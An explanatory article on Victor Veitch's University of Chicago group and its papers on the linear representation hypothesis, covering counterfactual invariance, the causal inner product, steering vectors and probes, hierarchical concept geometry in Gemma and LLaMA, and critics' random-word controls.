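# Victor Veitch's University of Chicago group and the linear representation hypothesis

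## Victor Veitch, the Chicago group and the Google connection

Victor Veitch is a statistician at the University of Chicago who works on causal inference, the statistical study of what happens when someone changes something, and on how large language models encode meaning. These models turn text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and compute with them. Since 2023, Veitch and a small group of students and colleagues have studied the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes human-understandable concepts as directions in its vector spaces. If the hypothesis is right, the change from "male" to "female", or from English to French, corresponds to a direction, and a researcher can use linear algebra to read or alter what the model is about to write. Researchers had worked with versions of this idea for about ten years before the Chicago group tried to define it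 precisely.

### Career and present posts

Veitch came to the subject from physics. According to the University of Chicago's July 2023 page *Victor Veitch*, he worked on quantum computing at the University of Waterloo, took a PhD in statistics at the University of Toronto under Daniel Roy, and won the Pierre Robillard award for the best statistics thesis in Canada. He then did a postdoc at Columbia University with the groups of David Blei and Peter Orbanz. In April 2020 he announced on Twitter that he would start at Chicago in January 2021 and work at Google as a research scientist until then. However, a University of Chicago article from around the time of the move, *Victor Veitch, First UChicago Data Science Faculty, Builds "Safe and Credible" AI*, describes his new position as split between Chicago and a continuing role in the causality group at Google Cambridge.

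Of Veitch's two posts, the one at Chicago is easy to confirm as current. *Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how much randomness to allow when training models to reason, lists Veitch in both the Department of Statistics and the Data Science Institute. A University of Chicago faculty list from 2025 or later gives Veitch's rank as assistant professor.

The biography on that faculty list mentions Veitch's Google post, but in the same words as the 2023 page, so it may have been copied forward and is poor evidence of a current job. Better evidence comes from the title slide of a conference talk given on 25 April 2025, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025), which lists Veitch's affiliation as "UChicago / Google". An unofficial copy of Veitch's X profile from 2026 lists "University of Chicago /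 Google DeepMind". Veitch therefore probably still works for Google too, now under the DeepMind name, though the evidence for this is weaker than for Chicago.

Veitch's connection to Google does not make the geometry research a Google project. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which began the series and appeared at a major conference in 2024, lists Chicago as Veitch's only affiliation. So does *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). The group runs many of its experiments on Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download. The main test model in the first paper was Meta's LLaMA-2.

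### The group and its funders

Kiho Park is the first author of all three geometry papers. Park studied statistics and mathematics at Seoul National University and began a PhD at Chicago in September 2021, with Veitch as adviser. Yo Joong Choe also worked on all three papers, first from Chicago's Data Science Institute and more recently from the business school INSEAD. Yibo Jiang of Chicago's computer science department was the fourth member of the project on categories and hierarchies, according to slides for a talk about it (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). Todd Nief, also at Chicago, joined for the 2026 paper on steering, which means changing a model's output by moving one of its internal vectors. Outside the geometry work, Lin Gui of the statistics department was one of three lead authors on *Let it Calm*.

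Both the first geometry paper and the 2026 one acknowledge funding from the US Office of Naval Research, under the same grant number, and from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long funded work on AI safety.

*The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chicago dissertation from June 2026, combines the three studies into one account. It covers two-valued concepts such as male and female, then categories and hierarchies, and finally a steering method meant to change only the target concept. Park very probably wrote it. A notice in the University of Chicago's *Student Seminars* (2025) lists Park as presenting a master's thesis with the same title, and the University of Chicago (2026) calendar lists a dissertation defense by Park scheduled in the same department for April 2026.

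### Why safety, and why causality

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asks researchers in its network why they care about AI existential safety. On its *Victor Veitch* page, Veitch answers that strong AI may plausibly arrive in the near future and will have a major effect on the rest of human history, "so, we should get it right". His other reason is that safety work keeps leading to questions that are fundamental for understanding machine learning in general. In the University of Chicago article, he calls the alignment of AI with human values "one of the most important problems facing humanity today", which the article connects with an interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

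Causality matters here because a system can predict well by relying on whatever happens to accompany the right answer, and then fail when circumstances change. Prediction systems "often do a great job for really stupid reasons", as Veitch put it in the same interview. He hoped to use the mathematics of cause and effect to bring some human knowledge of how the world works into their behavior. He said the aim is for systems to behave in line with people's values, though in the long run their behavior need not look like human decision-making at all.

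Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked this out for programs that classify text. Veitch listed affiliations with both Google and Chicago, and the other three authors listed only Google Research. They started with a test that practitioners already used, which involves changing something in the text that shouldn't matter and checking whether the prediction changes. For example, a program that judges sentiment should treat "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" alike. If it doesn't, it has learned a spurious correlation.

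Such failures are easy to recognize and surprisingly hard to define. The 2021 definition uses counterfactuals. Let X be the text, f(X) the prediction, and Z the attribute that should not count. Write X(z) for the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had differed. The predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

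No ordinary dataset contains both X(z) and X(z′), because each reviewer writes only one review. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that an invariant predictor must produce in the available data, and they found that this pattern depends on the direction of causation.

A shopping site might want to predict from a review's text how many "helpful" votes it will get, without the prediction depending on the review's sentiment. In this case, the text causes the votes. If book buyers write more positive reviews than other customers and also click "helpful" more readily, sentiment and votes will be correlated for reasons unrelated to the text. The output f(X) of an invariant predictor must then be statistically independent of the sentiment Z, written f(X) ⊥ Z.

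Another example is a program that predicts a film's star rating from a written review, where the prediction should not change if the review mentions Hugh Grant instead of Adam Sandler. Here the causation runs the other way, since the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. An invariant predictor's output may now differ between comedies and romances overall, because their average ratings may differ. But among films with the same rating Y, the output must be independent of genre: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

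In either case an engineer can add a penalty during training that grows as the model departs from the right condition. The two conditions generally conflict, though, so choosing the wrong causal story can mean throwing away useful information or failing to get invariance at all. (If Z is sex or race, the conditions turn out to be two well-known and usually incompatible standards of fairness, demographic parity and equalized odds. On this account the causal structure of the problem decides which of them follows from counterfactual fairness.)

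Under assumptions stated in the paper, the invariant predictor that does best on the training data is also the best invariant predictor in a new setting where the spurious association has changed but the causal relations have not. The paper acknowledges that the independence conditions follow from invariance but do not guarantee it, because they concern predictions in aggregate, while the definition concerns each individual text. In the paper's text classification experiments, enforcing the independence conditions still brought models close to invariance.

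In the 2021 work, a good predictor's prediction stayed the same when an attribute of the input changed. The later language-model papers instead change an attribute of the *output*, for instance from "king" to "queen", and everything else about the output should stay the same. Both concern what happens when one attribute changes alone, and Park and colleagues define a concept as "any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation".

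### From "is it true?" to "what does it mean?"

On 9 December 2023 Veitch gave a short talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, on the first geometry paper. The AI safety organization FAR.AI has published the talk with a transcript. Veitch (2023) called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom". The original plan had been to find out whether the hypothesis was true, but Veitch "quickly abandoned" that and started asking what it means.

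The question of what "linear" means mattered in practice because researchers were using the word for several different findings, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. The question was still under discussion in September 2026, when *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concluded that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they count as the same.

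### How a language model chooses a token

To see what the candidates for "linear" are, one needs the last step of a language model's computation. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It first turns the text so far, x, into a *context vector* λ(x). It also holds a fixed *token vector* γ(y) for every token y that it could output. (The papers call these embeddings and unembeddings.) Both kinds of vector have the same number of entries, d, so the model can multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This gives the dot product λ(x)·γ(y), a single score for how well the token suits the context. The softmax rule then turns the scores into probabilities:

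P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. For LLaMA-2 that means about 32,000 of them.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens and two-entry vectors. The context vector is (2, 1), and the token vectors are (1, 0) for "king", (0, 1) for "queen" and (0, 0) for "friend". The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "king" a probability of about 67%, "queen" 24% and "friend" 9%.

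The formula has one consequence that matters for everything later. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and the long sum in the denominator cancels. Take logarithms, and what remains is

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The relative probability the model assigns to two words thus depends on the context vector only through its dot product with the difference between their token vectors. This follows from softmax alone, without any hypothesis about meaning, and it is why differences between token vectors are a natural place to look for concepts.

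The formula also determines the theory's scope. The first paper does not cover the many intermediate layers that produce λ(x), where much practical interpretability work happens. However, Park and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that softmax is also used outside next-word prediction, in the attention mechanism inside these models and in systems such as CLIP, which match images with text.

### Three meanings of "linear"

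Park and colleagues found at least three ideas in the literature under the same name. The oldest, which they call the *subspace* notion, goes back to the word vectors of the early 2010s. The vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" points in roughly the same direction as the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". If all such counterfactual pairs (outputs that differ only in the concept of interest) share a direction, it is natural to say this direction represents the concept.

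Under the *measurement* notion, a concept is linear if a linear probe can read it off. A probe is a simple classifier that somebody trains on a model's context vectors, for example to tell whether the next word will be in French. It learns a vector β and a constant b such that

logit P(French | λ) = β·λ + b,

where the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). In the toy model no training is necessary. Suppose the next word is known to be either "king" or "queen". By the equation for the two words' log ratio, the logit of "queen" is (2, 1)·(−1, 1) = −1, which corresponds to a probability of about 27%.

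The third notion is *intervention*. Here a concept is linear if it has a steering vector, which changes that concept in the output and nothing else when added to the context vector. Adding an English-to-French vector should make the model continue in French without changing what the text is about. In the toy model, adding (−1, 1) to the context vector changes it to (1, 2), which swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen" and leaves "friend" at 9%.

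In the toy model, the difference between two token vectors also happens to work as a probe and as a steering vector, because the example is small and symmetrical. It is not obvious that the three should be related in a real model.

A probe can detect a concept without being a good steering vector for it. Suppose that French text were disproportionately about men. A probe for French could then use signs of men as well as signs of French, and it would score better by doing so. This is the kind of spurious correlation discussed in the 2021 paper, but inside a language model. Using the probe as a steering vector may make the text more masculine as well as French. The difference between the representations of an English word and its French translation avoids this problem if the two words differ only in language.

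Researchers usually measure how similar two concepts are by the ordinary Euclidean angle between their vectors, but nothing in a language model's training singles out that way of measuring angles. In the 2023 talk, Veitch claimed that the softmax rule, together with a better-chosen measure that the group calls the causal inner product, makes all the notions of "linear" equivalent.

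## How a two-valued concept becomes a direction

To prove Veitch's claim that the different meanings of "linear" coincide, Park and colleagues begin the first geometry paper by defining a concept without using vectors. They treat a concept as a hidden variable W that is influenced by the text so far and in turn influences the next token. After "He is the", for example, the pronoun makes W = male likely, which makes "king" more likely than "queen". They cover only concepts with two values and give each an order, such as male⇒female, so that the reverse change gets the opposite sign.

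Nobody can observe the concept W directly, so Park and colleagues define it by its counterfactual pairs, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). They write Y(0) for the first token in each pair and Y(1) for the second. They assume that the concept's value can be read from the token, so "king" always means male.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values has an output. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because no word can be turned into French and Russian at once. Separable concepts may still be correlated in ordinary text, since separability only requires that every combination be possible.

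### From word pairs to a probe

A concept has a direction among the token vectors, written γ̄_W, if every counterfactual pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so "queen" can lie further from "king" than "woman" does from "man". It must be positive, because otherwise the step from "queen" to "king" would count as a step towards female.

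The link to probes then takes one line. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities, with λ for the context vector, gives

logit P(Y(1) | the next token is Y(0) or Y(1)) = α λ·γ̄_W.

If the next token is known to be "king" or "queen", the context vector and γ̄_W therefore give the odds between them, and the same direction works for "roi" and "reine". This probe needs no training, so it cannot pick up spurious correlations as a trained one can. The theorem gives only the odds within such a pair, not the overall probability that the next word will be feminine.

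### From sentence pairs to a steering vector

A concept's direction among the context vectors needs a separate definition. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the vectors of two contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The vector λ̄_W is the direction for W if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W for every pair in which the second context makes W = female more likely and doesn't change the probabilities of any separable concept given W.

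Applying the probe formula to λ₁ and λ₀ shows how the two kinds of direction must relate:

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0, and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0 for every Z separable from W.

The steering theorem follows. Adding cλ̄_W to a context vector changes the logit for "queen" against "king" by αc(λ̄_W·γ̄_W), which grows with c. It doesn't change the logit for "roi" against "king", because αc(λ̄_W·γ̄_Z) is zero when Z is the concept English⇒French.

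Sentence pairs that meet this definition are hard to find, because swapping "He" for "She" may change more than the gender of the next word. Word pairs are much easier to collect, so it would be useful to compute λ̄_W from γ̄_W, but this requires a way to measure angles.

### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities they produce, and different sets of vectors can produce the same probabilities. For example, multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A leaves all context-token dot products unchanged.

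Suppose concepts W and Z have token directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the context vector is (2, 3). The matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds a token vector's second entry to its first. The inverse transpose of A subtracts a context vector's first entry from its second.

| | Before recoding | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of W | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of Z | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Context vector | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
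| Score of the context on W | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the context on Z | 3 | 3 |
| Dot product of the two directions | 0 | 1 |
| Covariance-based product of the two directions | 0 | 0 |

A model would produce exactly the same text with either set of vectors, but the two directions are at right angles in one set and at 45 degrees in the other. The ordinary angle between two concepts' directions is therefore not, by itself, evidence about how the concepts are related.

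### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues start by requiring that causally separable concepts be perpendicular. An inner product generalizes the dot product and can be written ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv for a suitable symmetric matrix M. They call an inner product causal if ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable.

Such a product unites the two kinds of direction. The vector Mγ̄_W has a dot product of zero with every separable γ̄_Z and a positive one with γ̄_W, and these are the conditions that λ̄_W has to satisfy. If there are enough separable concepts to fill the space, only one direction satisfies them, so up to scale

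λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W.

A list of word pairs is then enough to produce both a probe and a steering vector, but the requirements are demanding. In a space of d dimensions, W needs d − 1 separable concepts with linearly independent directions, or 4,095 for LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 dimensions.

Nobody can list enough concepts to solve for M, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about the vocabulary. They assume, for example, that if a token drawn at random from the vocabulary is French, you learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are uncorrelated when W and Z are separable and γ is the vector of a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The two might well be correlated in running text.

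The usable formula then takes a few steps. Take d concepts that are all separable from one another, scale their token directions to length one under the causal inner product, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Because the directions are perpendicular,

GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

By the vocabulary assumption, the covariance matrix of the d numbers λ̄_k·γ is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹. Since λ̄_k = Mγ̄_k,

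GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹, and so Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity matrix, Cov(γ) and M⁻¹ are equal, which gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Anyone with the token vectors can compute this without specifying any concepts. It amounts to whitening the token vectors (rescaling them until their covariance matrix is the identity) and then using the ordinary dot product. The last row of the table shows the effect. If the covariance matrix starts as the identity, recoding changes it to [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) under that inverse is 1 − 1 = 0. The same cancellation happens for any invertible A.

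The weak point is D, whose entries measure how much the vocabulary varies along each concept. Setting D to the identity assumes that it varies equally along all of them. Park and colleagues say they "do not have a principle for picking out a unique choice of D". The identity is simple, and it is also convenient, because if the entries of D were unequal, M would depend on the concept directions that the formula is meant to avoid using.

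### Early tests on LLaMA-2

The experiments examined 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model that is small by present standards. Of these, 22 came from a standard collection of word analogies and covered relations such as verb forms, plurals and capitals of countries. Four were pairs of languages, and the last was the contrast between common and uncommon words. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and male⇒female had 11.

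Park and colleagues estimated each direction by averaging the differences within its word pairs. They tested each pair against an average that excluded it, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up with the estimated direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This is perhaps unsurprising, since it is hard to say what the relation between a bus and its seats has in common with other relations between a whole and a part.

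Under the estimated causal inner product, most concepts were nearly perpendicular, but verb forms clustered together, and so did language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, which makes sense because German capitalizes all its nouns, while French and Spanish have similar rules. The ordinary dot product also did fairly well in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. In Google's Gemma-2B, however, it failed to reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still worked.

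The comparison with Gemma is the stronger evidence, because directions can easily end up nearly perpendicular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, relay the objection that whitening can do this even to random vectors. Park and colleagues also checked that separable concepts were uncorrelated across the vocabulary. But with M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the covariance they measured algebraically equals the causal inner product of the two directions, so this check adds no independent support.

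The probe test used passages of random length from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed from word pairs alone, separated the two sets, but the male⇒female direction did not. The test goes a little beyond the theorem, since the passages were not matched and the next token was not limited to a known pair.

The steering test used 15 prompts, written by GPT-4, for which "king" was the model's most likely next token. Adding the male⇒female vector raised "queen" relative to "king" and hardly changed "King" relative to "king". Adding the French⇒Spanish vector changed neither ratio much. These shifts are the same for every prompt, because the log ratio is linear in the context vector, so the 15 prompts amount to a single test of each vector. (The group later criticized judging steering by such logits.)

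The most probable token does depend on the prompt. After "Long live the", it was "king" before steering, "Queen" at a steering strength of 0.1, and "queen" from 0.2. By 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five, which now included "lady" and "woman". In theory, steering should have kept the ratio of the probabilities of "Queen" and "queen" constant, but their order changed, so the gender vector also contained some capitalization.

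Other prompts gave less tidy results. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token at a strength of 0.2 was "her", which is feminine but ungrammatical. At higher strengths, "woman" came first and "queen" second.

### Why training might produce directions

These tests show directions in a finished model but don't explain how they got there. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, including Veitch, offer an explanation based on a simplified model of language. In their model, a context settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. They prove that if a trained model gives a concept the same odds whatever the other concepts are, the vector differences between tokens that differ only in that concept are parallel, at least within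 part of the space. This condition is strict, so they also study gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's vectors step by step during training. When a context rules out one value of a concept, training pushes the probability of the wrong tokens towards zero by driving the token vectors further and further apart. In a simplified version of this task, gradient descent pushes every pair for a concept apart in the same direction in the long run. Simulations with three to seven concepts produced nearly parallel differences, with average cosines above 0.97 (1 would be exactly parallel). In LLaMA-2, the difference between a French sentence and its Spanish translation lined up better with related word-pair directions than with others, but much less closely than in the simulations. The proofs assume that every combination of concepts has its own token, which is false of real vocabularies,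 and the result about gradient descent covers only one part of training, so the paper doesn't show that a real model must have linear directions.

### What the definitions leave out

Some of the limits come from the vocabulary. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no single token vector and Park and colleagues had to drop it. Other tokens have several unrelated uses. The French word "est" is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrogen", and all three uses share one vector, which adds noise that Park and colleagues could not remove.

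Some word pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. The English⇒French pair "April" and "avril" differs in capitalization as well as language, and the common⇒uncommon pair "bad" and "terrible" also differs in strength. Averaging over many pairs helps only if these extra differences cancel out, and some concepts had fewer than ten pairs. Other features have no natural opposite. Lee and colleagues give the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in one of their models.

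The restriction to the final context vector is a more serious gap, because Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually show the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. For example, Agarwal, Navani and Barez studied a 28-layer model in which probes and steering for traits such as sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues regard the reason for this middle-layer pattern as an open problem. They add that the theorem about word-pair directions does not automatically cover ordinary probes, because each probe learns its own direction from labeled examples.

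In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study those middle layers and separate two claims that researchers often conflate. A layer *stores* features linearly if its activity is a sum of one vector per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A later layer can *read* them linearly if, for each feature, the dot product of that activity with some probe vector recovers the feature's strength. A feature's storage and probe vectors can differ. For example, if a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) recover both strengths exactly, even though the storage vectors are 45 degrees apart. Each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' storage vectors. Park and colleagues' condition λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0 has the same form, with a steering vector for one concept and a reading direction for another.

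The distinction affects how many features a layer can hold. Suppose there are m possible features, at most k of them active at once. If later layers can use any method to read them, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs no more than about k² log m dimensions, and that the requirement cannot be much lower. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed when any method is allowed, and quadruples it when reading must be linear. In both cases, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer can still hold a great many linearly readable concepts.

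Some concepts do not fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to solve problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. No single direction can represent a circle, but Engels and colleagues still consider such features linear in a weaker sense, because the circle lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

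The positions between the days may not mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors around the circle at an early layer and found that the output changed in steps, staying nearly constant near each day and shifting quickly in between. If the circle represented continuous time, moving halfway towards the next day should make the model predict a later hour. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved the vectors towards the center of the circle instead of placing them between the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They tested only days of the week, which are discrete, so a concept such as color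 might behave differently.

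## How categories and hierarchies are represented, and the dispute over the evidence

The first geometry paper defines a concept by pairs of words, which fails for a concept like "is an animal" because "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. It also doesn't explain how the representations of "animal", "mammal" and "dog" relate to one another. In the second geometry paper, Choe and colleagues extend the theory to both problems. The work won the best paper award at an interpretability workshop in 2024 and was given an oral presentation at the ICLR conference in 2025, an honor for the top 1.8% of submissions. Critics, however, argue that random words produce the same geometry.

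### Giving a concept a length

Choe and colleagues describe an attribute by the set of tokens that have it. For example, the set for "mammal" contains "dog" and "cats". One attribute is *subordinate* to another if its set lies inside the other's, as the set for "mammal" lies inside the set for "animal". A contrast such as mammal⇒bird is subordinate to "animal" because "mammal" and "bird" both are.

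Steering towards "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. If it changed those odds, the vector would represent some mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The first paper's definition allows this because it only requires steering to leave causally separable concepts unchanged, and mammal⇒bird is not causally separable from "animal" (nothing is both a mammal and not an animal). The new definition therefore requires steering to leave subordinate concepts unchanged as well.

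This requirement turns out to be very restrictive. Write g(y) for a token's vector after centering and whitening, which make the ordinary dot product serve as the causal inner product. Let u be a vector of length one that points towards "animal". Adding αu to the context vector changes the log odds of "cat" against "dog" by

αu·(g("cat") − g("dog")).

Since dog⇒cat is subordinate to "animal", this change must be zero, so "cat" and "dog" have the same projection onto u. The same goes for any two animal words, and for any two words that are not animals, such as "car" and "flower". An animal word must have a higher projection than a non-animal word, or steering would not favor animals. Every token in the vocabulary therefore has one of two projections onto u.

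Subtracting the same vector from every token vector leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so Choe and colleagues can move the origin until the non-animal words project to 0. The animal words then all project to some positive number b, and the vector for "animal" is

ℓ_animal = b u.

The gap between the two groups gives the concept a length as well as the direction it had in the first paper. Choe and colleagues expect the projections in a trained model to scatter around b and 0 by amounts that are small compared with b.

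### Polytopes and right angles

Once the vectors representing concepts have lengths, they can be meaningfully added and subtracted. The difference ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal is a direction for mammal⇒bird, and the category {mammal, bird, fish} is represented by the polytope with corners ℓ_mammal, ℓ_bird and ℓ_fish.

If the model can give the members of a category any combination of probabilities, the polytope is a simplex, which for three members, such as mammal, bird and fish, is a triangle. If the three vectors lay on one line instead, moving along it could not make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes "fish" more likely without changing those odds.

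The result about hierarchies comes from the difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. All mammals have the same dot product with it. All other animals share a lower one, and non-animals have a dot product of zero. Adding this difference to the context vector therefore favors mammals over other animals without favoring one mammal over another, so it is a direction for the contrast between other animals and mammals. That contrast is subordinate to "animal", so steering towards "animal" must not affect it. Under the causal inner product, this means the two vectors are perpendicular:

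ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The vector for "mammal" is thus the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it. The vector for "dog" adds a further refinement, perpendicular to the earlier ones. The theorem also implies that mammal⇒bird is perpendicular to plant⇒animal. Because each refinement is perpendicular to the earlier ones, a more specific concept always has a longer vector, by Pythagoras' theorem. These results assume that the vectors exist, which only experiments can show.

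### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3

Choe and colleagues took a large set of hierarchies from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into groups of synonyms and links each group to more general ones. They expanded each group to include all the words below it in the hierarchy, as well as plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They then kept the 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2B.

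They estimated each vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates groups. The vector points in the direction of C⁻¹m, where m is the average of the group's token vectors and C is their covariance matrix, and its length is the projection of m onto that direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the group's own words differ, as the theory requires. C needs some statistical smoothing before it can be inverted, because a group has far fewer words than the space has dimensions. Using m alone worked less well because the words' projections varied more.

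Choe and colleagues fitted each group's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the remaining 30%. They divided every projection by the value that the theory predicts for members, so members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 on average for most groups, and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. A vector fitted to some of a group's words therefore generalizes to the rest, but only if the words keep their own token vectors. Random words are a fairly easy comparison, though, because a mammal is harder to tell from a bird than from an arbitrary word.

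They also measured how steering along a parent contrast affects the logits of word pairs. The table gives averages and standard deviations over all pairs.

| Parent contrast | Change in parent | Child contrast | Change in child |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

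The averages match the theory well, but the standard deviations are large enough to matter. A change of 1.22 in a logit multiplies the odds by about 3.4, so steering from plants to animals can noticeably favor a particular reptile over a particular mammal, even though it favors neither class on average. Choe and colleagues also fitted the vectors for this test to all the words, including the ones they tested. Because the estimator selects directions along which a group's words vary little, the small averages for the child contrasts are partly a result of the fitting.

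Across the noun hierarchy, a parent's vector was also nearly at right angles to the difference between the child's and parent's vectors, with a cosine close to 0. This was not the case when Choe and colleagues left out the whitening and used ordinary angles. The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

### The same shapes from random words

The first version of the work had few controls. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on concepts for which it should not work. They made up five categories, each a list of unrelated words, and these formed simplices just as the animal categories had. Animal categories also formed simplices in a model with random, untrained token vectors. When they tested emotions, words for joy had projections near zero on the vector for sadness, whereas they expected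 opposites to point in opposite directions.

They blame the combination of whitening and high dimension. Whitening spreads the token vectors out as evenly as it can, and in a small enough vocabulary it can make them all perpendicular. Suppose there are six tokens, with perpendicular vectors a, b, c, d, e and f of length one. Declare the first three to be "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and call the first blegg a "lant" and the second a "nant". None of these words means anything. Take the average of each group as its vector:

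ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3, ℓ_lant = a, ℓ_nant = b.

Every blegg has a dot product of 1/3 with ℓ_blegg, and every rube has 0. The squared length of ℓ_blegg is also 1/3, so it meets the definition exactly. Then

ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

and ℓ_blegg·(ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) is 0 as well. (It is important to use the average here. With the sum a + b + c, the first product would be 1 − 3 = −2.) The invented hierarchy has all the right angles that the theory predicts for a real one.

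Gemma-2B represents about 256,000 tokens as vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02, so the example still holds approximately.

### What the controls can rule out

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and pointed to a revised version with several new ones. The final paper includes them.

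In one control, Choe and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. Park concluded, correctly, that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles. But the control is weak, because unrelated vectors fail the test even when everything is random. If z and p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between z − p and p is about −0.71. The bleggs pass the test because their word list contains the lants' list.

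Shuffling the token vectors keeps the lists nested but removes their meaning, and the right angles remained when all the words were included. Both sides agree on this. An appendix to the final paper derives the result for random vectors in general, using much the same calculation as the six-token example. Right angles estimated from complete word lists are therefore not evidence that the model represents a hierarchy.

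In the most important control, Choe and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each group, so that a child group's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosine then fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors, about ten times the typical magnitude for random directions, but stayed close to 0 with the real vectors.

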